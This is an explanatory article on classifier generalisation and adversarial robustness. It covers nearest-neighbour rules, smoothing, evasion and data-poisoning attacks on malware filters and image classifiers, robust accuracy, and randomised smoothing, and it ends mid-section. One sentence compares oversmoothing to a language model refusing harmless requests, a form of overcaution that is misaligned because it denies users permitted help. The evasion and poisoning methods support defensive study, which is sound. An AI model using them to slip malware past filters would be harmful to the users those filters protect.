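# Why generalising from similar cases makes a classifier both accurate and exploitable

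## How does a classifier decide a case it has never seen?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, and a malware filter sorts files into malicious and benign. In machine learning, a training procedure derives the sorting rule from training examples, which are past cases labelled with their correct class. After training, the classifier receives new cases without labels, and hardly any of them match a training example exactly. It assigns each one a class based on its resemblance to the training examples.

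Applying a rule learned from known cases to new ones is called generalisation. It lets a filter catch a malicious file that nobody has examined, provided the file resembles known ones. But the filter also classifies files that resemble nothing in its training data. An attacker can search for such files, or add a few similar examples of his own to the training data, and may then be able to choose how the filter classifies them. Researchers disagree about how much of this weakness comes from sparse data and how much from what models learn where data are plentiful.

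The idea is about a thousand years old. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) traces it to the *Book of Optics*, in which the scholar Alhazen explained visual recognition as a comparison with the most similar known object. Alhazen's procedure assigned no class to a new object that was too unlike everything familiar, a step that the standard modern versions leave out. Declining to classify an input, and passing it to a person or a fallback, is now called abstention.

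### Features, distance and density

A computer compares cases using numbers that describe them, called features, such as the size of a file, how often it calls a certain system function, or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. A case with two features is a point on a plane, and a case with a thousand features is a point in a thousand-dimensional input space. The closer two points are, usually in straight-line distance, the more similar the computer treats the cases as being. The designer chooses both the features and the way to measure distance, and Chen and Shah warn that a poor choice can make prediction impossible.

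A classifier assigns a class to every point in the input space, including points far from any training example. The decision boundary is the surface where the assigned class changes.

Training density is the number of training examples within a fixed distance h of a given input. If a random new case has probability p of landing within h of the input, a training set of n cases from the same source will have about n × p examples there. A region is sparse when that number is close to zero. Sparse regions are normal in a space with many features. If the range of each feature is divided into ten intervals, one feature gives ten cells and ten features give ten billion. A million training examples would leave at least 99.99% of those ten billion cells empty.

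Some sparse regions are empty because no naturally occurring cases fall there. Others contain a rare subpopulation, a recognisable group of similar cases, such as legitimate programs written in an obscure language.

### Two meanings of generalisation

*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes generalisation as a process, in which a learner builds a general rule from examples or extends an existing one to new situations, from a finished model's ability to make accurate predictions on new data. When engineers say a classifier "generalises well", they mean it in the second sense, that the classifier makes few errors on new cases drawn from the same source as the training data. They usually check this by holding back some labelled cases during training and testing the classifier on them afterwards.

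The classical mathematical theories of generalisation assume that training cases and new cases come independently from one distribution, and Ilievski and colleagues note that no guarantees exist in the general case once the new data differ. An error rate is also an average over cases, weighted by how often they naturally occur. A region where natural cases almost never fall has almost no effect on that average, whatever the classifier answers there. So a malware filter can generalise well, as measured by accuracy, while its answers across most of the input space are close to arbitrary. An attacker does not draw files at random from the natural supply, so the error rate is a poor guide to their chances of getting past the filter.

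The Bayes-optimal classifier always picks the most probable class, and no rule that uses the same features can be more accurate. If η(x) is the probability that a case with features x is malicious, this classifier labels the case malicious when η(x) is at least ½, and its decision boundary lies where η(x) equals ½. It still makes mistakes because cases with identical features can belong to different classes. Where η(x) is 0.9, for example, it is wrong one time in ten, while a rule that labels those cases benign is wrong nine times in ten. Nobody knows η in practice, so training is an attempt to estimate it, or at least whether it is above or below ½, from a finite set of examples.

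### The smoothness assumption

A classifier that extends past decisions to a new case assumes that the case will share the label of similar ones, which logic does not guarantee. The standard statement of this assumption comes from research on semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones. In *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006) first give the simpler version used in ordinary supervised learning: if two points are close, their outputs should be close too. They observe that without some such assumption, a finite training set could never support conclusions about a possibly infinite number of unseen cases.

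The semi-supervised version of the smoothness assumption adds a condition about density. If two points *in a high-density region* are close, their outputs should be close. This condition is needed because unlabelled cases show where data are common but not which class they belong to, so they can help only if density and class are related. Since closeness carries along a chain of neighbouring points, two points linked by a path through a high-density region probably share a label even when they are far apart. If a sparse gap separates them, the assumption doesn't imply that their labels match or differ.

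For classification, this means the decision boundary should run through sparse regions, because a boundary through a dense region would split a cluster of similar cases into different classes. Chapelle and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits. A figure exactly on the boundary between 0 and 1 would probably look like a very elongated zero, which people seldom write. This helps accuracy, since the classifier is least certain where it has the fewest cases to decide. However, someone who wants to fool the classifier can write a very elongated zero on purpose.

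The same chapter adds a manifold assumption, which is that data with many features tend to lie close to a surface of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Each photograph of a face has millions of pixels, but the photographs vary with only a few quantities, such as pose, lighting and expression. If learning can follow that surface, it needs only enough examples to cover the surface rather than the much larger space around it, but the classifier still assigns a class to every point in that space.

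A classifier applies the assumption by smoothing, which means giving nearby inputs the same or similar outputs. The assumption covers only regions where data is dense, but most classifiers apply the same rule everywhere, including sparse regions where the assumption doesn't support it.

### Three ways to extend past decisions

The k-nearest-neighbour rule is the most literal implementation of generalising from similar cases. It stores all the training examples, finds the k closest to the new case (the query), and returns their majority label. With k = 1, it copies the label of the closest example, even if that label is wrong. A larger k averages out mislabelled or atypical examples but includes examples further from the query, and much statistical theory concerns how to choose k. The rule always uses the k closest examples, even when all of them are very far from the query.

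In a distance-weighted vote, every training example counts, but nearer ones count more. Chen and Shah describe it as an election in which the voters have unequal weight. A common weight is exp(−s²/2), where s is the distance from the query to the example divided by a bandwidth, a number that sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. An example at the query's position has weight 1; at one bandwidth the weight is 0.61, at two it is 0.14 and at four 0.0003. The classifier adds up the weights for each class and returns the class with the largest sum. That class's share of the total weight measures the classifier's confidence.

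A neural network classifies an input by passing it through a series of layers, without consulting a list of examples. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on the training examples. The numbers that reach the last layer are also features, but learned ones. The last layer uses them to compute a score for each class, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Two inputs with nearly the same learned features therefore get nearly the same scores. Like the other methods, a network treats near cases alike, but training determines which cases count as near. A photograph of a dog shifted a few pixels to the left may be far from the original in raw pixel values but close to it in the features of a good network.

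It is debatable how literally to take this. *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (2025) makes the strong claim that networks fundamentally measure an input's distance from learned prototypes, even where their internal signals appear to work differently. The link is firmer for other popular methods. Chen and Shah explain that random forests and boosting, which combine many decision trees, are weighted nearest-neighbour methods with a learned distance. The weaker observation about learned features is enough to explain why networks extend decisions to similar cases.

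The similarities a classifier learns may differ from the ones people see. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the example of a vision system that can identify hundreds of makes and models of car but may not capture that cars and airplanes are both large vehicles made mostly of metal. Two inputs that look alike to a person can also be far apart in the classifier's learned features, and some attacks depend on this.

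### A malware filter with one feature

A toy filter computes a single number from each file, and what the number measures does not matter. The training set contains four malicious files, at 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, and one benign file at 5.0. The filter uses the distance-weighted vote with a bandwidth of 1, so each training file's vote has weight exp(−d²/2), where d is its distance from the query.

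A query at 1.3 is 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 away from the malicious files, which have weights of 0.956, 0.995, 0.995 and 0.956. The benign file is 3.7 away and has a weight of about 0.001. The filter classifies the query as malicious because the malicious files account for 99.97% of the total weight of 3.90. The table gives the same calculation for three more queries.

| Query | Malicious weight | Benign weight | Total weight | Verdict |
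|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3.902 | 0.001 | 3.90 | malicious, 99.97% |
| 3.55 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 | on the boundary |
| 5.0 | 0.006 | 1.000 | 1.01 | benign, 99.4% |
| 9.0 | under 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | benign, over 99.99% |

The filter is slightly more confident at 9 than at 1.3, based on less than a ten-thousandth of the evidence. More strangely, it is also more confident at 9 than at 5.0, where its confidence is 99.4%. The query at 5.0 is at exactly the same point as a benign training file, while the query at 9 is four units further out, away from every file in the training set.

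This happens because the classifier divides each side's votes by the total, so its confidence reflects only how much heavier one side's votes are than the other's. Moving right shrinks every weight, but the malicious files' weights shrink faster because those files are farther away. With each unit, the benign file's weight relative to even the nearest malicious file's grows by a factor of about thirty. The reported confidence leaves out the total weight, which would have revealed the problem. Neural networks also compute their percentages by dividing by a total, and they too can be overconfident far from their data.

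The nearest-neighbour rule shows that the training set does little to determine the verdict at 9. With k = 1, the closest file is the benign one at 5.0, so the verdict is benign. With k = 3, the malicious files at 1.6 and 1.4 also count, so the verdict is malicious by two votes to one. These methods all agree at 1.3, but at 9 the answer depends on which method the designer happened to pick.

### Attacks, and how to measure resistance to them

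*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a standard vocabulary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks partly by when they happen. Evasion happens after training, when the attacker changes the input but leaves the classifier as it is. Poisoning happens during training. The term includes tampering with the model's internal parameters, but the form that exploits generalisation is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds or changes training examples. For example, a malware author can evade a filter by rewriting his program until the filter passes it, or poison the filter by uploading mislabelled files to a collection from which the filter's maker takes training data.

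An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that the classifier gets it wrong. The alteration must leave the true class unchanged. If it makes a malicious file harmless, a classifier that labels the file harmless is correct. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, a small budget stands in for the requirement that a person should not notice the change. Program files have different constraints, since the program must still run, and Vassilev and colleagues report that methods built for images often produce unusable results when applied to such data.

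*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) defines an input's robustness radius as the shortest distance from it to another input that gets a different answer. In the toy filter, this is the distance to the boundary at 3.55. A malicious file at 1.3 has a radius of 2.25, so its author needs to raise the feature by slightly more than that to get a benign verdict. The query at 9, with a radius of 5.45, is the hardest in the table to flip by evasion, but it has the least evidence behind it, so a large radius does not show that a verdict is well founded.

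Wang and colleagues point out that a classifier can have a large radius at every input only if it gives them all the same answer, since any boundary has points right beside it. They instead measure the share of cases from the natural distribution that the classifier gets right under every change within the attacker's budget. They call this share astuteness, but it is usually called robust accuracy and measured on test cases. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered cases that the classifier gets right.

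Suppose five new files reach the toy filter with the same feature values and true classes as the five training files. Clean accuracy is 100%. With a budget of 1, robust accuracy is also 100%, because the file closest to the boundary, the benign one at 5.0, has a radius of 1.45. At a budget of 2, robust accuracy drops to 60%, because the benign file and the malicious one at 1.6 are now within reach of the boundary. (The measure includes the benign file even though few people would want to disguise a harmless program as malware.) At a budget of 2.6, robust accuracy is zero. Because robust accuracy for the same filter depends on the budget, a figure for it means little unless the budget is given.

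With one feature, it is easy to find the boundary and read off the radius. With thousands, checking every permitted change is usually impractical, so experimenters run known attacks and count the cases the classifier still gets right. This count is an upper bound on the classifier's robustness, because a better attack might cause errors in some of those cases. Vassilev and colleagues describe many defences that seemed to work against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. They list adversarial training among the few approaches that have held up. It adds inputs altered to fool the current model, with their correct labels, to the training set, and usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs.

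## How much should a classifier smooth where examples are plentiful?

Each method of extending past decisions has some way to control how much it smooths. The k-nearest-neighbour rule uses k, and the distance-weighted vote uses the bandwidth. A neural network has no single number for this, but its training affects how quickly its output can change as the input changes. Where training data are dense, a classifier needs very little smoothing for good accuracy. It needs much more to resist evasion, but too much smoothing makes it ignore differences that matter.

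### How far one neighbour gets

With k = 1, the nearest-neighbour rule smooths as little as it can, and it still does well. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, showed that with two classes, its error in the limit of a large training set is at most 2R*(1 − R*), where R* is the error of the Bayes-optimal classifier. If R* is 5%, the bound is 9.5%. Their proof assumed some conditions on the distribution of cases, which Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, showed were unnecessary.

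With enough data, the nearest training example lies almost exactly at the query, so both have nearly the same probability η of being malicious. Their labels are two separate draws with that probability, and the one-nearest-neighbour rule errs when the draws differ, which happens with probability 2η(1 − η). At η = 0.95, its error rate is 9.5%, against 5% for the Bayes-optimal rule, because noise in either the query's label or the neighbour's can cause an error.

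The exact limit is the average of 2η(1 − η) over all cases, which can be well below the ceiling. Suppose the label is certain in nine cases out of ten and a coin toss in the tenth. R* is again 5%, but copying a neighbour's coin toss is no worse than any other guess, so the one-nearest-neighbour error is also 5%. The rule reaches the ceiling when all cases are equally uncertain. Cover (1982) put the result loosely in *This Week's Citation Classic*, saying that half the classification information in an infinite training set lies in the nearest neighbour.

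Using more neighbours quickly removes most of the remaining excess error. At η = 0.95, a majority of three neighbours is wrong about the likelier class only 0.7% of the time, and the rule's error falls from 9.5% with one neighbour to 5.7%. With five neighbours it is 5.1%. The error approaches R* if k grows without bound while k/n, the share of the training set that votes, shrinks to zero. Increasing k averages out the noise in the neighbours' labels, and shrinking k/n keeps the neighbours close to the query.

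### What "close" means with many features

All of this assumes that a query has close neighbours. Suppose training examples evenly fill a cube with edge 1, and a smaller cube inside it holds 1% of them. With d features, the smaller cube has volume 0.01 and edge 0.01^(1/d), which is 0.1 for 2 features, 0.63 for 10 and 0.955 for 100. So with 100 features, a neighbourhood holding 1% of the data covers more than 95% of the range of every feature, and a vote inside it is hardly local. This is one form of the curse of dimensionality.

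More data reduces error more slowly when there are more features. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, analyse nearest-neighbour methods under a standard smoothness condition. In its simplest version, η changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. With n examples and d features, the best guaranteed squared error in estimating η then falls in proportion to n^(−2/(2+d)). Halving that error requires 4 times as much data with two features, 64 times as much with ten, and about two quadrillion times as much with a hundred.

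Nearest-neighbour methods work on images anyway, presumably because images come nowhere near filling the cube. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives conditions under which a nearest-neighbour classifier is correct both on the data manifold and within a set distance of it. The amount of data required grows with the dimension of the manifold, regardless of the number of input features. The model assumes that each class has its own manifold and that the label of every point on it is certain, and the second assumption matters a great deal.

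### Too little smoothing

Suppose a filter classifies each file by its three nearest training files, and a malicious file lies in a region where η is 0.95. In a few places nearby, three neighbouring training files all have benign labels by chance. The probability of this for a given group of three is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If the region contains 24,000 separate groups, there is a 95% chance that at least one is all benign, and an attacker who can move the file into the middle of that group gets a benign verdict. Adding training data makes the attack easier, because the same number of groups fits into a smaller region and the nearest all-benign group is closer.

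Wang and colleagues formalise this reasoning. They prove that for any fixed k, the robustness radius shrinks to zero as the training set grows, at any point where η is continuous and lies strictly between 0 and 1. Accuracy barely suffers, because the pockets of misleading labels take up so little of the space that a random new case seldom lands in one. Regions where labels are certain have no such pockets, and Wang and colleagues prove that a small k gives answers that are both correct and robust in the interior of those regions. This agrees with Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's result for k = 1.

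To remove the pockets, the vote has to be reliable everywhere, including at the point an attacker would choose. Wang and colleagues show that k of order √(dn log n) is enough. With that many voters, *every* ball containing k training examples very likely has close to the expected share of malicious labels. The rule then agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier wherever η stays away from ½ throughout the neighbourhood, and its robustness approaches that classifier's. It can't be expected to do better, and if the two classes lie close together, the Bayes-optimal boundary itself runs close to both.

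This is a lot of neighbours. For a million examples with ten features, √(dn log n) is about 12,000, ignoring the constants in the theorem. For 2,000 images of 784 pixels each, a data set Wang and colleagues use in their experiments, it is about 3,500, which is more than the number of images. They consider such values too high for practical use, but leave open whether robustness requires them.

### Voting once, during training

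Their practical alternative moves the vote to the training stage. It prunes the training set, then applies the ordinary one-nearest-neighbour rule to the remaining examples.

For every training example, the algorithm first averages the labels of the nearest 3 ln(2n/δ)/Δ² examples, where n is the number of training examples and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. It accepts the majority label only if the average is more than Δ away from ½. The experiments used Δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.1, so with 2,000 training examples, more than 95% of about 157 neighbours must agree.

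The algorithm first keeps every example whose label matches the result of its poll, provided that every training example within distance r got the same result. It then adds back as many of the other examples as possible without leaving two examples with opposite labels within r of each other. This stage removes a stray example labelled benign in the middle of a malicious cluster. Given a very large training set, the pruned classifier has a robustness radius close to r in dense regions where one class clearly predominates.

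Wang and colleagues tested the method on three data sets with different training densities:

- Halfmoon, an artificial set with two features and 2,000 training examples.
- Abalone, where the task is to tell from seven physical measurements whether a shellfish is older than 10.5 years, with 500 training examples.
- Images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7 from the MNIST collection, with 784 pixels and 2,000 training examples.

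They compared it with the plain one-nearest-neighbour rule and with two versions that add adversarial examples to the training set. Some attackers had full knowledge of the classifier and its data. Others could only query the classifier, and prepared the altered inputs on a substitute model.

On Halfmoon and Abalone, the pruned classifier beat all the others at every attack size when the attacker had full knowledge. On the digits, it was slightly less accurate under small attacks and more accurate under large ones. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because the digits are sparse for their number of dimensions and votes from distant neighbours are less informative. The tests used only a handful of known attacks, so a better attack might change the ranking.

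### Fitting noisy labels exactly

Pruning discards suspect labels, but practitioners often train a neural network until it reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. Belkin and colleagues prove that this need not hurt accuracy, though statisticians long regarded it as a mistake.

One of their constructions is a vote among k neighbours, each weighted by its distance from the query raised to a negative power. A training example's weight grows without limit as the query approaches it, so at the example itself the rule returns the recorded label, even if that label is wrong. A short distance away, the other neighbours outvote it. For suitable powers, and with k growing at the right rate, the rule's error still converges to R*.

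Each wrong label therefore causes errors only in a small region around it. In a second construction, these regions shrink as dimensions are added. The method divides the space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) with training examples at the corners, and interpolates between the corner labels. If one corner of a simplex in d dimensions has the wrong label, the method errs on about 1/2^d of the simplex, while the one-nearest-neighbour rule errs on about 1/d of it. With ten features, those fractions are about 0.1% and 10%.

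The pockets never disappear, though, if every label has some chance of being wrong. Belkin and colleagues show that, for any chosen distance, a large enough training set leaves every point in the input space within that distance of a point where the rule contradicts the Bayes-optimal classifier. As the training set grows, the share of natural cases that fall into these pockets tends to zero, so accuracy can approach the best possible while errors remain close to every input. Belkin and colleagues point out that neural networks similarly tolerate random noise but fail under a targeted search, and they conjecture that this may be a general weakness of rules that fit their training labels exactly.

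This seems an incomplete account of real image classifiers. The theorem holds only if there is a mislabelled example close to every point, and no real training set has that in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Networks trained on handwritten digits are also easy to fool, although people hardly ever disagree about what those digits are.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, tested a larger vote on such digits. They compared an ordinary neural network with a vote among 75 neighbours, measuring closeness either in raw pixels or in the features the network had learned. The budget is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered image.

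| Classifier (MNIST digits) | Clean accuracy | Average change needed to alter the answer | Accuracy at a budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 98.8% | 1.47 | 13.6% |
| 75 neighbours, learned features | 98.7% | 2.11 | 50.1% |
| 75 neighbours, raw pixels | 94.6% | 3.14 | 76.8% |

The theoretical formula gives about 23,000 neighbours for the full MNIST training set, so 75 works surprisingly well. This is probably because the labels are nearly certain, and few neighbours are enough in that case. The robustness figures are upper bounds from heuristic attacks, and the plain network was tested with a different attack from the other two, so the gaps between the rows are only approximate. Still, the vote on raw pixels resists the largest changes, but it makes over four times as many mistakes on unaltered digits as the network does.

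### Too much smoothing

The toy malware filter from the previous section has four malicious training files and one benign one. If it uses the nearest-neighbour rule with k = 5, all five files vote on every query, and every file in the world comes out malicious by four votes to one. Nobody can evade this filter, because its robustness radius is infinite, but it also blocks every harmless program. (A language model that refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one makes a similar mistake.)

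Unlike an ordinary evasion attack, which changes the classifier's answer but not the true class, an attack on an oversmoothed classifier can change an input's true class without changing the answer. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) called the resulting inputs invariance-based adversarial examples and found many of them for ordinary image classifiers.

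The method depends on a network in which every step has an inverse, so its output contains as many numbers as the input image. The first 1,000 are the scores for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and classification ignores the rest. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to find the image that produces both. The resulting images looked like the second photograph, but the network gave them exactly the first photograph's scores in all 1,000 classes. The network's error rate on ordinary photographs was 29.5%, similar to standard networks of the time. For a standard network that has no inverse, a gradual search also found images whose scores closely matched those of a different photograph.

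A lack of data does not explain this. In a simpler test, the network learned to distinguish points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 10. It reached 100% accuracy, but Jacobsen and colleagues could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one, along directions their method identified, without changing the network's prediction.

They trace the problem largely to cross-entropy, the standard training objective, which rewards a high score for the correct class. Once a few features predict the labels, nothing in the objective makes the network use any others. To test this, they added a single pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that indicated the digit. A standard network then made no errors on images with the pixel but misclassified 74% of images without it. When they used background textures to indicate the digit and then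 shuffled them, the error was 88%. A modified objective, which penalises leaving information about the class in the ignored numbers, cut the invertible network's error from 57% to 35% in the pixel test and from 74% to 60% in the texture test.

Networks like these smooth too much, though no designer intended it. Their learned features omit differences that people consider decisive, so the networks treat very different images as similar.

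### When robustness training overshoots

Defences against evasion are designed to smooth the classifier's decisions. Adversarial training, for example, trains the network to give the same answer for every input within a set distance, the perturbation budget, of each training example. If the budget is larger than the example's distance to the true boundary, giving the same answer throughout means misclassifying inputs on the other side. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether published defences had smoothed past the true boundary.

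They kept every change within a fixed budget, because the attack is trivial without one. Any 8 that a classifier mistakes for a 3 could count as a 3 that had been altered into an 8. The budget limited either how many pixels could change or how much each pixel's brightness could change (by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1). They used MNIST, which was the only image dataset at the time on which anyone had achieved strong robustness to large budgets.

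For each of 100 test digits, the attack searched for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the test digit to resemble it. The attack did not use any classifier. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The pixel-count attack succeeded on 55 of the 100 digits, usually by changing about 25 of the 784 pixels. The brightness attack succeeded on 21 at a budget of 0.3 and on 37 at 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and at a budget of 0.4 this worked 88% of the time.

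The defended models did worse than the undefended one on images that people now placed in a different class. The undefended network matched the new human label on 80% of the successful pixel-count attacks, while the three models that best resist pixel-count evasion matched it on 47%, 38% and 27%. At a brightness budget of 0.4, the undefended network matched the human label on 51% of the successful attacks, while a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60% matched it on only 8%.

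The clearest example is a model whose developers had proved that, at a budget of 0.4, it keeps the correct answer on at least 87% of test digits. When Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 images from their automatic attack, it gave the original label for 96%. It agreed with the human labellers on only 63% of those images and only 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is valid, but under its definition an unchanged answer is correct even after the digit has turned into another one.

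Such a model can still have high clean accuracy because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up. Hardly any test image lies between a 3 and a 5, so a model can move its boundary well past the true one without losing accuracy. Crude features also work better on MNIST than they should. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and small changes to the image hardly affect it, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits brought the models closer to human judgement, although those trained for large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

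A smaller budget reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because straight-line distance and similar measures match human judgement poorly. In one ImageNet example, a change of size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is invisible, so no single budget is right for both. A distance measure that always agreed with people would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task itself, since a nearest-neighbour rule using it would never make a mistake.

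### Randomised smoothing

Designers can also add smoothing to a finished classifier. In randomised smoothing, the computer makes many copies of the input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the strongest robustness guarantee that can be derived from the vote alone.

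With two classes, if the winning class gets a share p of the vote, no change smaller than R = σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5, a 60% majority gives an R of 0.13, a 90% majority gives 0.64 and a 99% majority gives 1.16.

When an attacker changes the input, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The worst case for the proof is the classifier that loses votes fastest under this shift, among all those that could have produced the vote share p. Its boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. After a shift of size s, its vote share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), which stays above one half as long as s is less than R. Every other classifier with the same p keeps at least this share, so the guarantee requires no knowledge of how the classifier works. It therefore extends to large networks, which earlier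 methods of proof could not handle.

The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, and noise with σ = 0.5 moves it a distance of about 194, while the guaranteed radius is around 1. Normal training includes no pictures this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues added the same noise to the training images.

The table gives their results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a guarantee of at least the stated radius. A radius of 1 covers changing one pixel value across its full range, or a thousand values by about 3% of the range each.

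| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Guaranteed radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These results give a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas tests against known attacks give only an upper bound. The computer has to estimate p from a sample, so each guarantee has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close.

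The votes are the classifier's own answers, so voting adds no evidence from the training data. The toy filter has almost no support for its benign verdict at 9, but it would also label nearly every noisy copy of that query benign, and the formula would certify the full distance of 5.45 to the boundary. Each certificate also covers only one input. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) says there is little research on certified robustness across a whole distribution of inputs, and derives a bound that combines a guaranteed radius with the expected error on new cases.

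### Which classes lose

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, show that noise affects a class much more if it occupies a compact region of the input space, even if it has as many training examples as the rest. Suppose a class occupies a ball of radius 1. In d dimensions, noise with standard deviation σ moves a copy by about σ√d. Once that distance exceeds the radius, most copies of even the central point land outside the ball and are classified as another class. With two classes, the smoothed classifier no longer predicts this class for any input once σ reaches 0.65 in 3 dimensions, or 0.14 in 50.

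Mohapatra and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained without noise had between 78% and 96% accuracy in every class. After smoothing with σ = 0.12, at least one class fell to 0% and another rose to 100%. With σ = 0.5, more than three quarters of the classes were at 0%. Adding noise during training helps considerably because it expands the compact classes, but it helps unevenly. A network trained this way recognised 67% of cats and 92% of cars at σ = 0.12. At σ = 1.0, it recognised 22% of cats and 68% of ships, its best class. Training on 10 or 25 noisy copies of each image instead of one narrowed the gap slightly, but training on 50 widened it.

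Beyond a certain point, more noise also reduces the average guaranteed radius across all images. As σ rose from 0.12 to 3, the mean radius for correctly classified images grew from 0.34 to 1.80, but the mean for all images, with misclassified ones counted as zero, peaked at about 0.5 and then fell to 0.32. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that designers should limit σ and fit the training noise to the shape of the data.

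They also calculate that if a class's region lies entirely within the smallest ball that encloses all possible images, nothing in it can be certified once σ reaches 0.708. But Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of ImageNet test images with σ = 1.0, so the regions of those images' classes must extend beyond that ball, into parts of the input space that contain no images.

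## What does a classifier do where it has few or no examples?

Training changes a classifier only in response to its errors on the training examples. Where it has no examples, training has no errors to correct, so the classifier's answers there depend on the form of the model and on what it learned from examples elsewhere.

Some pixels near the corners of MNIST digit images are black, with value 0, in every training example. A neural network multiplies each pixel by a weight, and training adjusts that weight in proportion to the pixel's value, so a pixel that is always 0 keeps its random starting weight. This does no harm on natural digits, where these pixels are still 0. But if an attacker brightens a few dozen of them, their random weights can change the scores for reasons that have nothing to do with digits.

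*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that if the training data for a two-layer ReLU network lie in a flat subspace of the input space, the trained network's output still changes steeply in directions perpendicular to that subspace, although the data never vary in those directions. A step in such a direction can therefore change the network's answer. Starting from smaller random weights, or penalising large weights during training, reduces the effect.

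### Rare cases and impossible ones

Enough natural data will eventually fill the sparse regions that contain rare subpopulations, but no amount will fill the regions off the data manifold. For example, no camera produces a photograph with a faint, precisely patterned speckle over every pixel, so neither the training set nor the test set will ever contain one.

Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on how training data affect resistance to evasion. They report that adversarial examples commonly occur in low-density regions, which have too few samples to characterise them, and that classes whose examples lie close together tend to have higher robust accuracy. Most of the papers report experiments only on images, so the pattern may not hold for program files or text.

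### The first explanation

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example". Researchers hoped that deep networks could generalise to regions with no training examples nearby, such as views of a familiar object from a new angle, and assumed that a network would be reliable very close to its training examples. The paper tested that assumption by searching for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label.

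One MNIST network had a test error of 1.64%. Deliberately chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of images.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling seldom hits but which lie close to almost every image. It compared them to the rational numbers, which make up a negligible share of the number line even though there is one arbitrarily close to any point. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that this analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Belkin and colleagues showed that wrong labels can create such pockets, but real image collections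 have too few wrong labels to account for adversarial examples near almost every image.

### Why confidence can grow with distance

A better-understood mechanism applies far from the training data. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that scaling up almost any input far enough makes such a network almost certain of some class.

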